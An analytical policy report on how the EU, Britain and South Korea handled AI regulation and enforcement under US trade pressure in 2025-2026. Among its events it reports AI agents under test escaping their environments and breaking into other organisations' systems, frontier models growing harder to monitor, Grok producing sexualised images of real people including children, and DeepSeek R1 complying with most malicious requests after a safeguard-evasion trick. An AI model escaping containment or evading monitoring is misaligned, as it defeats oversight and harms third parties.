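The Commission first used its new powers within four weeks of gaining them. In late August it demanded information from some developers of the most advanced models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen would not name the recipients but said some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

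Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

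In October the Commission sent both companies formal requests for information. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

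*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the Act cover testing before release?

The Act may not apply to the summer's incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and several lawyers told reporters in October that the Commission therefore has no authority over the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

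Both positions have support in the law. Developers must evaluate an advanced model and consider how to reduce its risks before they release it in the EU, as Virkkunen stressed in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. It would be odd if the law let them do this carelessly. But the duty applies to companies that put a model on the market, and a company could argue that the exemption protects experiments on an unreleased model. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another organisation's computers is acting in the real world, though its developer did not mean to test it there. A company would also find it harder to invoke the exemption for a model that was already on sale.

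This uncertainty gives the Commission a legal reason to move slowly. If it lost its first case in court, developers could treat everything they do before release as outside the Act, and some of the worst accidents could happen at that stage. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend months of questions before a formal investigation, regardless of the trade talks.

### Caution about trade, or too few people?

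Several critics think the Commission is doing too little. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's party, negotiated on the abandoned liability law. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises his complaint that the Commission works too slowly for AI and that enforcement is "not on the level" it should be. In November three civil society groups, joined by members of the Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to support every step of enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market.

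The newsletter also summarises a *New York Times* report of 27 September, based on more than 20 interviews. According to the report, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more heavily, because they worried about economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. This is the most direct evidence that such worries have reached the top of the Commission, but it concerns new rules, not the enforcement of existing ones. The economic harm could come from American tariffs or simply from European companies falling further behind. The report also cites tight budgets and a shortage of staff.

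The AI Office is small for its task. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told the Parliament the office had more than 140 staff, just over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure for the unit. Twelve developers are above the systemic-risk threshold, so the unit has three or four people for each. Christoph cites a recommendation by the campaign group Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission plans to expand its capacity to evaluate models, but not until 2027.

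Staffing is also a political choice, though. Hiring another 120 people might cost €20 million a year, which is small compared with the EU's budget or the exports at risk. A Commission that wanted to avoid a dispute with Washington could leave the unit small, and to outsiders this would look like a hiring problem. But specialists who can evaluate frontier models are scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than the Commission does, so money alone would not fill the posts quickly.

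Looking at which work is late could help show whether a shortage of engineers or caution about trade explains the delay. A shortage of engineers should delay evaluations of models, which need expertise and computing power, but it should not much delay decisions to open investigations, which mainly require lawyers and the commissioners' approval. Caution about trade would delay investigations more, because a public case against an American company is more likely to provoke Trump than a confidential evaluation. Virkkunen's refusal in August to name companies is consistent with caution about trade, but regulators often keep early inquiries confidential. Regnier's public remarks in September about recalls do not fit that explanation well.

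Comparing how the Commission treats different developers would also be useful. A lack of staff should slow its work on Mistral as much as its work on OpenAI, whereas caution about trade should mainly protect the American companies. The Commission has not published its requests, so outsiders cannot yet make this comparison. It would be imperfect anyway, because France has often defended Mistral's interests in Brussels.

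The clearest evidence would come from inside the Commission, and an earlier case shows what it might look like. In September 2025 the Commission was about to fine Google for abusing its power in online advertising. Press reports said it held back after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected, while the EU was waiting for the United States to cut its tariff on European cars. A lack of staff can't explain the delay, because the Commission had plenty of competition lawyers and the decision was ready. But the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion only a few days later, on 5 September, and Trump threatened a Section 301 case the same day.

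So far the Commission is enforcing the AI Act at about its usual speed. It opened its Digital Services Act case against X in December 2023, before Trump returned to office and four months after that law's main duties for the largest platforms took effect. An investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026 would also come four months after the start of enforcement. The Commission took another two years to fine X, and at that pace it would issue its first fine under the AI Act around the end of 2028.

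If the Commission opens its investigations in December, while USTR is still taking comments on its proposed 15% tariff on European goods, fear of that tariff can't be holding the Commission back very much. A delay until January would be harder to interpret, because the Commission may be trying not to provoke Washington, or the 40 people reading the replies may not have finished.

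## The United Kingdom's choices on AI rules since 2025

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the EU already had an AI law to defend, but Britain's Labour government had only promised one. It also wanted a trade deal with the United States, American investment in data centres and a leading role in AI safety. The promised law could easily get in the way of the trade deal and the investment.

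Britain sold about £137 billion of services and about £60 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, according to official figures. Together these make up just over a fifth of British exports and about 7% of GDP, but tariffs apply only to the goods, which are worth about 2% of GDP.

### A bill that never appeared

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, notes that the government soon weakened this commitment. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, it promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reports that the planned bill would have made companies hand their models to what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI),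 a government body that tests frontier models. The largest developers were already doing this voluntarily.

In early 2025 ministers delayed the AI safety bill until the summer at the earliest. *Computing* attributes the repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the new American administration. Anonymous Labour sources told *The Guardian* that ministers hoped to please Trump's team, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. But a senior Labour source said there were still "no hard proposals" for what the law would contain, so it may have been far from ready anyway.

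By June the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had a different explanation. He postponed the bill by at least another year so that it could cover copyright as well as safety, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. This reason was unrelated to Washington, and it was plausible. Musicians, authors and their allies in the House of Lords had spent that spring trying to force AI companies to disclose their training data, and a narrow safety bill would have given them another chance to add amendments.

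The broader bill never appeared either. In a written answer in January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan gave no timetable and pointed to existing rules that apply to AI. By March the *Financial Times* was reporting that a bill was unlikely that spring, according to *DRCF Responsible AI Forum 2026* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The King's Speech in May did not include the bill.

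In July a minister told the Lords that the government preferred "context-specific regulation", in which existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a peer objected that AISI has no power to compel companies to cooperate. Regulating by sector may work well for a faulty medical device, but it works badly for a model that escapes its developer's control before anyone has bought it, because no sector regulator is responsible for that.

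The timing only partly fits a trade motive. Britain was seeking relief from tariffs when it first delayed the AI bill, but it reached a trade deal in May 2025 and postponed the bill again a month later. If tariffs had been the main obstacle, the deal should have made the bill easier to introduce. But the deal left much still to negotiate, and a cautious minister could have wanted to wait until those talks were finished.

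### The Paris declaration

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, France, India and Canada, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. Britain and the United States refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. It denied that it was following the United States.

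The declaration bound nobody, and several AI safety researchers thought it far too weak, so a government that cared about safety could have refused to sign it for the official reason. But a government with that complaint would probably not have delayed its own safety law in the same month. *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, a commentary from Queen Mary University of London, describes media accounts that attributed both decisions to a wish to align with Trump and avoid tariffs. A Labour MP gave *The Guardian* another motive at the time, the fear that American companies might stop working with AISI if Britain looked too restrictive.

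If Britain was seeking goodwill on tariffs, it got very little. An opinion piece in The Geopolitics points out that Britain failed to win an exemption from Trump's tariffs soon afterwards, despite intensive efforts. In April 2025 Trump announced a 10% tariff on British goods and 20% on goods from the EU, whose leaders had signed the Paris declaration. The declaration can't explain Britain's lower rate, because Trump's officials calculated the rates from each partner's trade balance in goods.

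### The technology agreement and its suspension

Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, and it promised cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart. Around the time of the visit, American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft. The agreement was not legally binding, and under its terms it would take effect only if the wider trade deal progressed.

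In December 2025 the United States suspended its Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain. According to press reports, American negotiators were frustrated by British food standards and other barriers to American goods, and disliked Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. A law on frontier AI does not seem to have been one of their complaints, presumably because Britain had not proposed one.

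Britain had avoided a confrontation over frontier AI, but the AI agreement was suspended anyway in a dispute partly about food. Britain then had less to lose by legislating, yet the next King's Speech still contained no AI bill. Ministers may have hoped to revive the agreement, or too few people in the government may have supported a bill by then.

The investment probably mattered more to the government than the exports. If a new tariff reduced British goods sales to the United States by a tenth, exporters would lose about £6 billion a year, or roughly 0.2% of GDP, until they found other buyers. The companies' pledges were worth five times as much, though they were spread over several years and some of the money would have come anyway. A government that had promised economic growth above all would also have noticed that ministers get more public credit for new data centres than for avoiding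 a tariff.

### The Grok images

Within weeks of losing the technology agreement, the same government confronted xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company, which develops the chatbot Grok and at the time also owned X. Around the new year, X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real women and children to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

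Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to order internet providers to block a site. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said all options were open. His government also brought forward a criminal offence of creating intimate images without consent and promised to ban "nudification" tools.

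Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, quickly warned that nothing was off the table if Britain banned X, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna threatened a bill to impose sanctions on both Britain and Starmer. But the administration was not united in defending the product. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said Vice President JD Vance had agreed with him that the images were unacceptable.

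X first limited image requests on its network to paying users, which Starmer's office called insulting to victims. On 14 January, X said that Grok on its network would no longer let any user edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block such images in places where they were illegal. Ofcom kept its investigation open. Weeks later, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still make sexualised images of people after the reporters told it that those people had not consented.

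Other governments acted as well, some more forcefully. The export figures are rounded from national statistics for 2024.

| Government | Action over Grok in early 2026 | Goods exports to the US as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Formal investigation of X from 12 January | about 2% |
| EU | Order to preserve documents, then a formal investigation from 26 January | about 3% |
| India | Order on 2 January to fix the problem within 72 hours | about 2% |
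| Indonesia | Block on Grok from 10 January to 1 February | about 2% |
| Malaysia | Block on Grok from 11 to 23 January | about 10% |

Malaysia had by far the most to lose, yet it went further against Grok than Britain or the EU did. Indonesia blocked Grok while finalising a trade deal with Washington, which it signed the following month. The EU opened its case weeks after the United States barred five Europeans over digital rules. The United States apparently imposed no tariff on any of these governments over Grok. California's attorney general also opened an investigation, which made it harder to present the foreign cases as attacks on American technology.

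These governments took limited risks. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked one product for a few weeks and restored it once the company promised changes. Britain never had to decide whether to block X, so the case doesn't show how it would have responded if the Americans had followed through.

### Why Grok was easier to confront than frontier AI

Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, and the United States had itself made it a crime in 2025 to publish intimate images without consent. Victims could go on television and describe what had happened to them. With frontier AI, a minister has to justify an immediate loss by pointing to an accident that may never happen, and experts disagree about how likely it is.

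Britain also already had a law and a regulator. Starmer could tell Washington that Ofcom makes its own decisions, and doing nothing would have meant failing to enforce an Act of Parliament. To regulate frontier models, ministers would have to write a new law and defend it through months of debate, during which lobbyists and American officials could object. The existing law had gaps even for Grok. Ofcom said it could not investigate the images people made in the separate Grok app because of the way the Act treats chatbots.

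The remedy was easy for xAI, which could switch off one feature without retraining its model or delaying the next one. No British ministry depended on Grok's image editor, and most people would have been pleased if xAI had withdrawn it from Britain. The government had more reason to worry about losing the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### The fear of losing access

By late 2026 ministers were openly citing the risk of losing access to frontier models as a reason not to legislate. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that an AI law might have this effect (Constantin, 2026, *UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He said no country could pass such a law alone and opposed a legal duty to test models independently before release. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026,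 *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

Reynolds's argument combines a fear about British customers with a fear about AISI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives some idea of what customers might lose, citing a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU, which has an AI law, is thus 4 percentage points worse off than Britain, which has none, and other European rules probably cause some of that gap. Stricter enforcement could widen the gap, but American developers have not abandoned the EU, where they must already evaluate their most advanced models. The Labour MP Liam Byrne argued in response to Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

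The fear about AISI is more convincing, because the institute gets to see models before release only as long as the developers agree. In October Narayan, by then AI minister, told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain access", which suggests that this access had been at risk. He added that AISI was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). According to Constantin, *The Guardian* also reported in December that officials feared a new regulator could lead to AISI losing its early access.

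This supply dependence leaves Britain in an awkward position. AISI's early tests are the main reason other countries take British advice on AI safety seriously. If the government gave AISI legal powers, AISI could test models sold in Britain without relying on the companies' goodwill, but it could lose early access to models that a company had not yet decided to release there.

Narayan gave other reasons at the Labour conference in the autumn. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because copyright law and a shortage of data centres prevent anyone from building it there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law. These barriers also don't remove the main danger, since a model built in California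 can harm people in Britain. The government had already declined to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, though it was considering narrower measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

### New powers in a cyber security bill

One of those measures is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary", and the government said it would consider using the bill to address the risk of losing control of AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government tabled an amendment on AI security incidents on 19 October and would set out the details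 in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

Smith, who opposes the amendment, says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise companies that refuse. The amendment could cover a developer if an energy company or data centre relied on the developer's model. If Smith is right, then seven weeks before Reynolds argued against legislating, ministers were seeking some of the powers Labour had promised in 2024.

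The two positions are compatible if the government mainly wants to avoid a conspicuous law aimed at American AI companies. A clause in a cyber security bill attracts less attention, and the United States accepts that countries protect their power grids. The EU's member states made a similar choice over Chinese equipment when they kept the power to ban suppliers but dropped the plan to name countries. The British bill was still before Parliament in late November. The government has no date for a separate law on frontier models as of early December 2026.

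### Mediating or avoiding a quarrel?

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in the summer of 2026, has spoken about AI risk far more than Starmer did. Yet Britain was not among the first signatories when 21 countries and the European Commission called for control of frontier AI on 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The call asked for mandatory testing before release.

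Burnham addressed the UN General Assembly the same day. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up global principles and standards during its G20 presidency in 2027, and called it America's closest ally, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian report. He also said governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reports that Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States alongside the push for global rules, which Trump rejects.

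There is a reasonable case for not signing the call. Its signatories included neither the United States nor China, and a country that hopes to bring those two into an agreement may be more useful if it has not joined one side. On 30 November Burnham also set out four specific "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact, named after the city that will host the G20 summit in November 2027. Under these, people could control AI systems and step in when they go wrong, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts could check how developers manage those risks, and AI would stay out of the hands of bad actors. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that AISI will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

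But signing would hardly have disqualified Britain as a mediator, since many of the countries it would need to persuade had signed. The call and Burnham's plan also differ on whether testing should be mandatory, the point that matters most to American developers. The call was for mandatory testing, whereas Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations. This does not necessarily mean he was afraid of Washington, since a government that refuses to require testing at home could not very honestly ask the world to require it.

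The choice of the G20 makes a strong agreement less likely. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block any guardrail he disliked, and it has no power to enforce what it agrees. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommends that Britain help middle powers cooperate, meaning countries with real influence but far behind the United States and China in AI. Such a group could agree on common testing rules without American consent, but Britain would then be confronting Washington, which it can avoid by acting as a mediator.

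Britain took a small step in that direction on 12 November, when it signed a statement with Norway, whose prime minister had headed the list of signatories to the September call. The two countries plan to share methods for testing advanced AI and to work together on computing and defence. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations and does not mention that call.

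The government made its priorities explicit in December, when it said it would seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That could postpone a British law until at least the end of 2027. Events may force the government to move faster. Burnham was speaking shortly after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he thought attackers had carried out with AI tools. Barker (2026) suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that his plans could change dramatically.

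Britain therefore seems to be both speaking up and holding back. Burnham has warned publicly about AI that improves itself without human control and has pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about it, which is more than a government trying to stay silent would do. But apart from the cyber amendment, he has done nothing that would bind an American company against Washington's wishes.

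### How much trade explains

Fear of losing exports probably influenced the first delay of the bill and the refusal in Paris, when Britain was seeking tariff relief and Labour sources were telling reporters about the need to please Trump. It explains much less of what followed. Britain kept its digital services tax through 2025 and into the summer of 2026, although the tax annoyed Washington far more than an unpublished bill could have. Unlike the bill, however, the tax had the Treasury defending it.

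Security dependence is harder to weigh because it barely changed over these two years. Britain relied on American intelligence and on American-made missiles for its nuclear submarines as much when it delayed the bill as when Ofcom opened its case against X. That dependence may limit how far any British government will go in confronting the United States, but it can't explain why this one acted over Grok and held back over frontier models.

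Access to models and American investment explain that difference better. A law on frontier AI would put both at risk, whereas a ban on undressing people in photographs posed little threat to either. Reynolds has publicly said as much about access. Ministers may find it easier to admit that they fear losing useful technology than that they fear losing car sales, so their statements could understate the role of trade. Still, Britain's need for American AI would give it a reason for caution even if it exported nothing to the United States.

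## South Korea's AI law, the US trade deal and DeepSeek

Unlike Britain, South Korea had already passed an AI law when Trump returned to office. Its AI Basic Act became law in January 2025 and took effect a year later. In 2024 China and the United States, the two countries that lead in AI, each bought about 19% of South Korea's goods exports, according to national statistics. Each share was worth about 7% of South Korea's GDP.

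South Korea's dependence on the United States and China is much less balanced in security than in exports. The United States keeps about 28,500 troops there and promises to defend the country against North Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary. If exports alone determined how a government treats its trading partners, South Korea would be about equally careful with American and Chinese AI companies.

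### What the AI Basic Act requires

The Act regulates AI in sensitive areas such as energy and lending, the labelling of AI-generated content, and the safety of "high-performance" AI. The safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that operators may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, written for American exporters, lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights as criteria alongside computing power.

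Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that when the law took effect, the government believed no model in the world met these criteria. The safety duties therefore applied to nobody on their first day. Outside estimates already put xAI's Grok 3 well above 10²⁶ operations, so the ministry either doubted those estimates or read the other criteria narrowly.

The Act also covers foreign systems that affect Korean users. A foreign provider without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it has at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in total annual revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million Korean users a day. The representative submits the provider's safety results to the ministry.

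The law's maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), whereas the EU's Act allows fines of billions of euros for the largest companies. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, and disobeying a corrective order. A developer that neglected its safety plan would therefore be fined only if it also disobeyed a corrective order. The ministry has suspended most investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths.

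Foreign developers have been slow to comply. By August 2026 only Anthropic had appointed and registered a representative, according to the Korean news report *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (이, 2026). Google was correcting its application and OpenAI had not completed one. The ministry planned to meet the companies, ask about the delay and encourage them to register.

### The trade deal and the platform law

In July 2025 South Korea agreed to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for a 15% tariff instead of the 25% Trump had threatened. The first version of the deal included nothing on digital rules, according to KEI's *What the Updated U.S.-Korea Trade Terms Signal for Investors and Policymakers*. In August, Trump threatened tariffs over digital regulation within hours of meeting President Lee Jae-myung at the White House.

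The White House published the final terms in November in its *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025). Both governments promised that American companies would not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in digital laws, "including network usage fees and online platform regulations". The clause does not name AI, but a law on chatbots could easily count as a law on digital services. In the same document, the United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines, so the Korean government had that approval to lose, as well as its tariff terms, if it broke its promises.

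The plan most affected was the Online Platform Act, which would restrict unfair conduct by dominant online companies in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American business groups had campaigned against it for years. Two days after the fact sheet appeared, Sang-Young Park (2025) reported that the government and the ruling party were expected to put the plan on hold. The Free Press Journal's *US Trade Concerns Delay South Korea’s Push For New Laws* (2025), a report on remarks by the head of the antitrust agency, then provided unusually direct evidence of trade pressure by attributing the delay to American trade concerns.

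American groups were still lobbying against the idea in late 2026. *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators*, another ITIF paper (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026), reports that the agency's average fine on an American company from 2016 to 2025 was 21 times its average fine on a Korean one, or three times if cases about abuse of a dominant position are excluded. This is weak evidence of bias, because the typical Korean offender is probably much smaller than Google.

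South Korea did not give way on everything. A month after the fact sheet, its National Assembly passed a law against false information online. The US State Department expressed "significant concerns" about the law (Park Ji-won, 2026, *US State Department expresses 'significant concerns' over Korea's 'fake news' law*), and some Republican lawmakers called it discriminatory. The Korean government rejected the lawmakers' complaint in August 2026 (Bahk, 2026, *Korea denies 'fake news' law discriminates against US tech firms*). In November the antitrust agency told large foreign platforms, including Apple, Google and OpenAI, to name representatives for consumer disputes by 21 January (Lee Min-hyung, 2026, *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*).

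Trump threatened South Korea again on 26 January 2026, four days after the AI Basic Act took effect. He said he would raise the 15% tariff to 25% because the National Assembly had not yet approved the trade deal. Korean newspapers then reported that the American embassy had written to the science minister two weeks earlier about the digital promises, so digital rules may have been part of the dispute.

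In July the trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, went to Washington as new Section 301 tariffs approached. He told members of Congress, Google and Apple that Korean digital laws did not discriminate against American companies, according to the Korean news site iNews24. The Korean government announced that Washington would keep to the 15% tariff cap, according to The Korea Times' *Korea says US to honor 15% tariff cap* (2026). None of these threats seems to have named the AI Basic Act.

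### Who softened the AI law?

The legislative record suggests that Korean companies had more to do with the AI law's leniency than American tariffs did. The National Assembly passed the law, including its 30 million won limit on fines, in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. Korean businesses were asking for more time by early 2025, and one lawmaker proposed a delay until January 2029, as Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) recounts in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, 98% said they were not ready to comply.

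The grace period also came before the digital clause. The ministry announced on 8 September 2025 that it would give companies guidance before imposing fines (The Asia Business Daily, *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*). Nine days later it said the grace period would last at least a year. The same announcement confirmed a duty to appoint local representatives, which falls only on foreign companies (The Asia Business Daily, *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*). A government trying mainly to please Washington would probably have dropped that duty first.

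American companies did try to change the rules. In October 2025, CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, objected to the draft decree's provisions on transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments (CCIA, 2025). The ministry still decided to finalise the decree largely as drafted, according to MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*.

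The dates do not entirely rule out trade pressure. The September announcement came two weeks after Trump's threat, and American companies also benefit from the grace period. In October 2026 Amazon's cloud business praised South Korea for putting guidance before punishment. But Korean companies had spent months asking for a delay, and the grace period spared them the same fines.

The government also wants South Korea to have its own frontier AI. In September 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that slowing down was a very different matter for a country still catching up than for the leading countries (박, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'*). His ministry planned to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데* (박, 2026).

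American export controls have strengthened this ambition. After Washington restricted and then partly restored foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos model, President Lee told ministers in July to prepare as if South Korea would lose access to it (서, 2026, *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"*). The fear of losing American models is an argument against regulating their developers in Britain, but in South Korea it is an argument for building a rival model, which gives the government a reason to go easy on all developers, including domestic ones.

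Trade pressure therefore explains the fate of the platform law much better than it explains the weakness of the AI law. Korean lawmakers have since considered making the AI law stricter in places. They introduced nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026). One would let the government designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, but others would relax the labelling rules.

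### The DeepSeek suspension

South Korea moved faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company based in Hangzhou. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and its free app quickly became popular around the world. Several Korean ministries blocked it on their computers in early February. On 15 February the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, had the company suspend new downloads. Existing users could keep the app, and anyone could still use the website.

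The legal ground for the suspension was data protection. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent. The data included users' prompts, which went to a cloud company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and accepted the suspension.

Downloads resumed on 28 April. By then DeepSeek had stopped sending users' prompts to the ByteDance company, published a privacy policy in Korean, added an age check and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. The commission also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already passed on.

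Other governments acted on similar grounds. The export shares are rounded from national statistics for 2024.

| Country | Action in 2025 | Ground | Share of goods exports going to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Suspension of new downloads, 15 February to 28 April | Data protection | about 19% |
| Italy | Order on 30 January to stop processing Italian users' data | Data protection | about 2.5% |
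| Australia | Ban on government devices from 4 February | Security of government systems | about a third |
| Germany | Request on 27 June for Apple and Google to remove the app | Data protection | about 6% |

Italy's regulator acted after DeepSeek claimed that European law did not apply to it. Berlin's data protection commissioner made the German request after asking DeepSeek to follow the rules or voluntarily withdraw its app. Apple and Google had to review the request but did not have to grant it. Taiwan and the Czech Republic also barred DeepSeek from government use.

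### China's mild response

China's foreign ministry said that the government told Chinese companies to obey local laws abroad and never required them to collect data illegally. It asked other countries not to turn trade and technology into political or security issues. China apparently imposed no trade restrictions on any of the four countries over DeepSeek. Australia, which depended most of the four on the Chinese market, kept its recently regained access for lobsters and wine. Xi Jinping visited South Korea that autumn for the first time in 11 years.

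China had treated South Korea much more harshly over a dispute between the two governments. In 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system whose radar China said could reach into Chinese territory. China stopped group tours to South Korea and closed most of the Chinese supermarkets owned by Lotte, the Korean company that had provided the land. The number of Chinese visitors fell by almost half in 2017, but Korean goods exports to China rose by about 14%, largely because Chinese factories needed Korean memory chips.

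China could treat the DeepSeek measures as a response to one company's failure to follow local rules, which the company could correct. Nobody was asking the Chinese government to change its own conduct, whereas Australia had done so over COVID-19. But China had other reasons for restraint. The app was free, so DeepSeek lost little revenue, and so many governments acted within a few weeks that punishing them all would have been expensive. China also faced new American tariffs and had reason to stay on good terms with its other customers.

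Data protection is a less reliable defence against American pressure. In June 2026 the Korean commission that had suspended DeepSeek fined Coupang about $410 million over a data leak. Coupang is an online retailer that does most of its business in South Korea but is listed in New York. Sun Media, a Taiwanese news service, summarised an American report that called the fine part of a pattern of disproportionate enforcement against American companies. The fine was one of the grievances Yeo went to Washington to answer. It also cost Coupang much more than the ten-week pause in downloads of its free app cost DeepSeek.

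### What the DeepSeek measures left alone

The measures against DeepSeek did little about the safety of its model. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre's parent department also promotes American AI exports, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

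A Korean privacy policy does not make the model refuse such requests. DeepSeek lets anyone download R1, so a Korean company can run it on its own servers without sending data to China. That would remove the regulators' main objection to the app, but the model would be just as easy to misuse.

The AI Basic Act's safety duties do not fill this gap. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training R1's base model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold for those duties.

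## The United States and China: chip sales, rare earths and talks on AI safety

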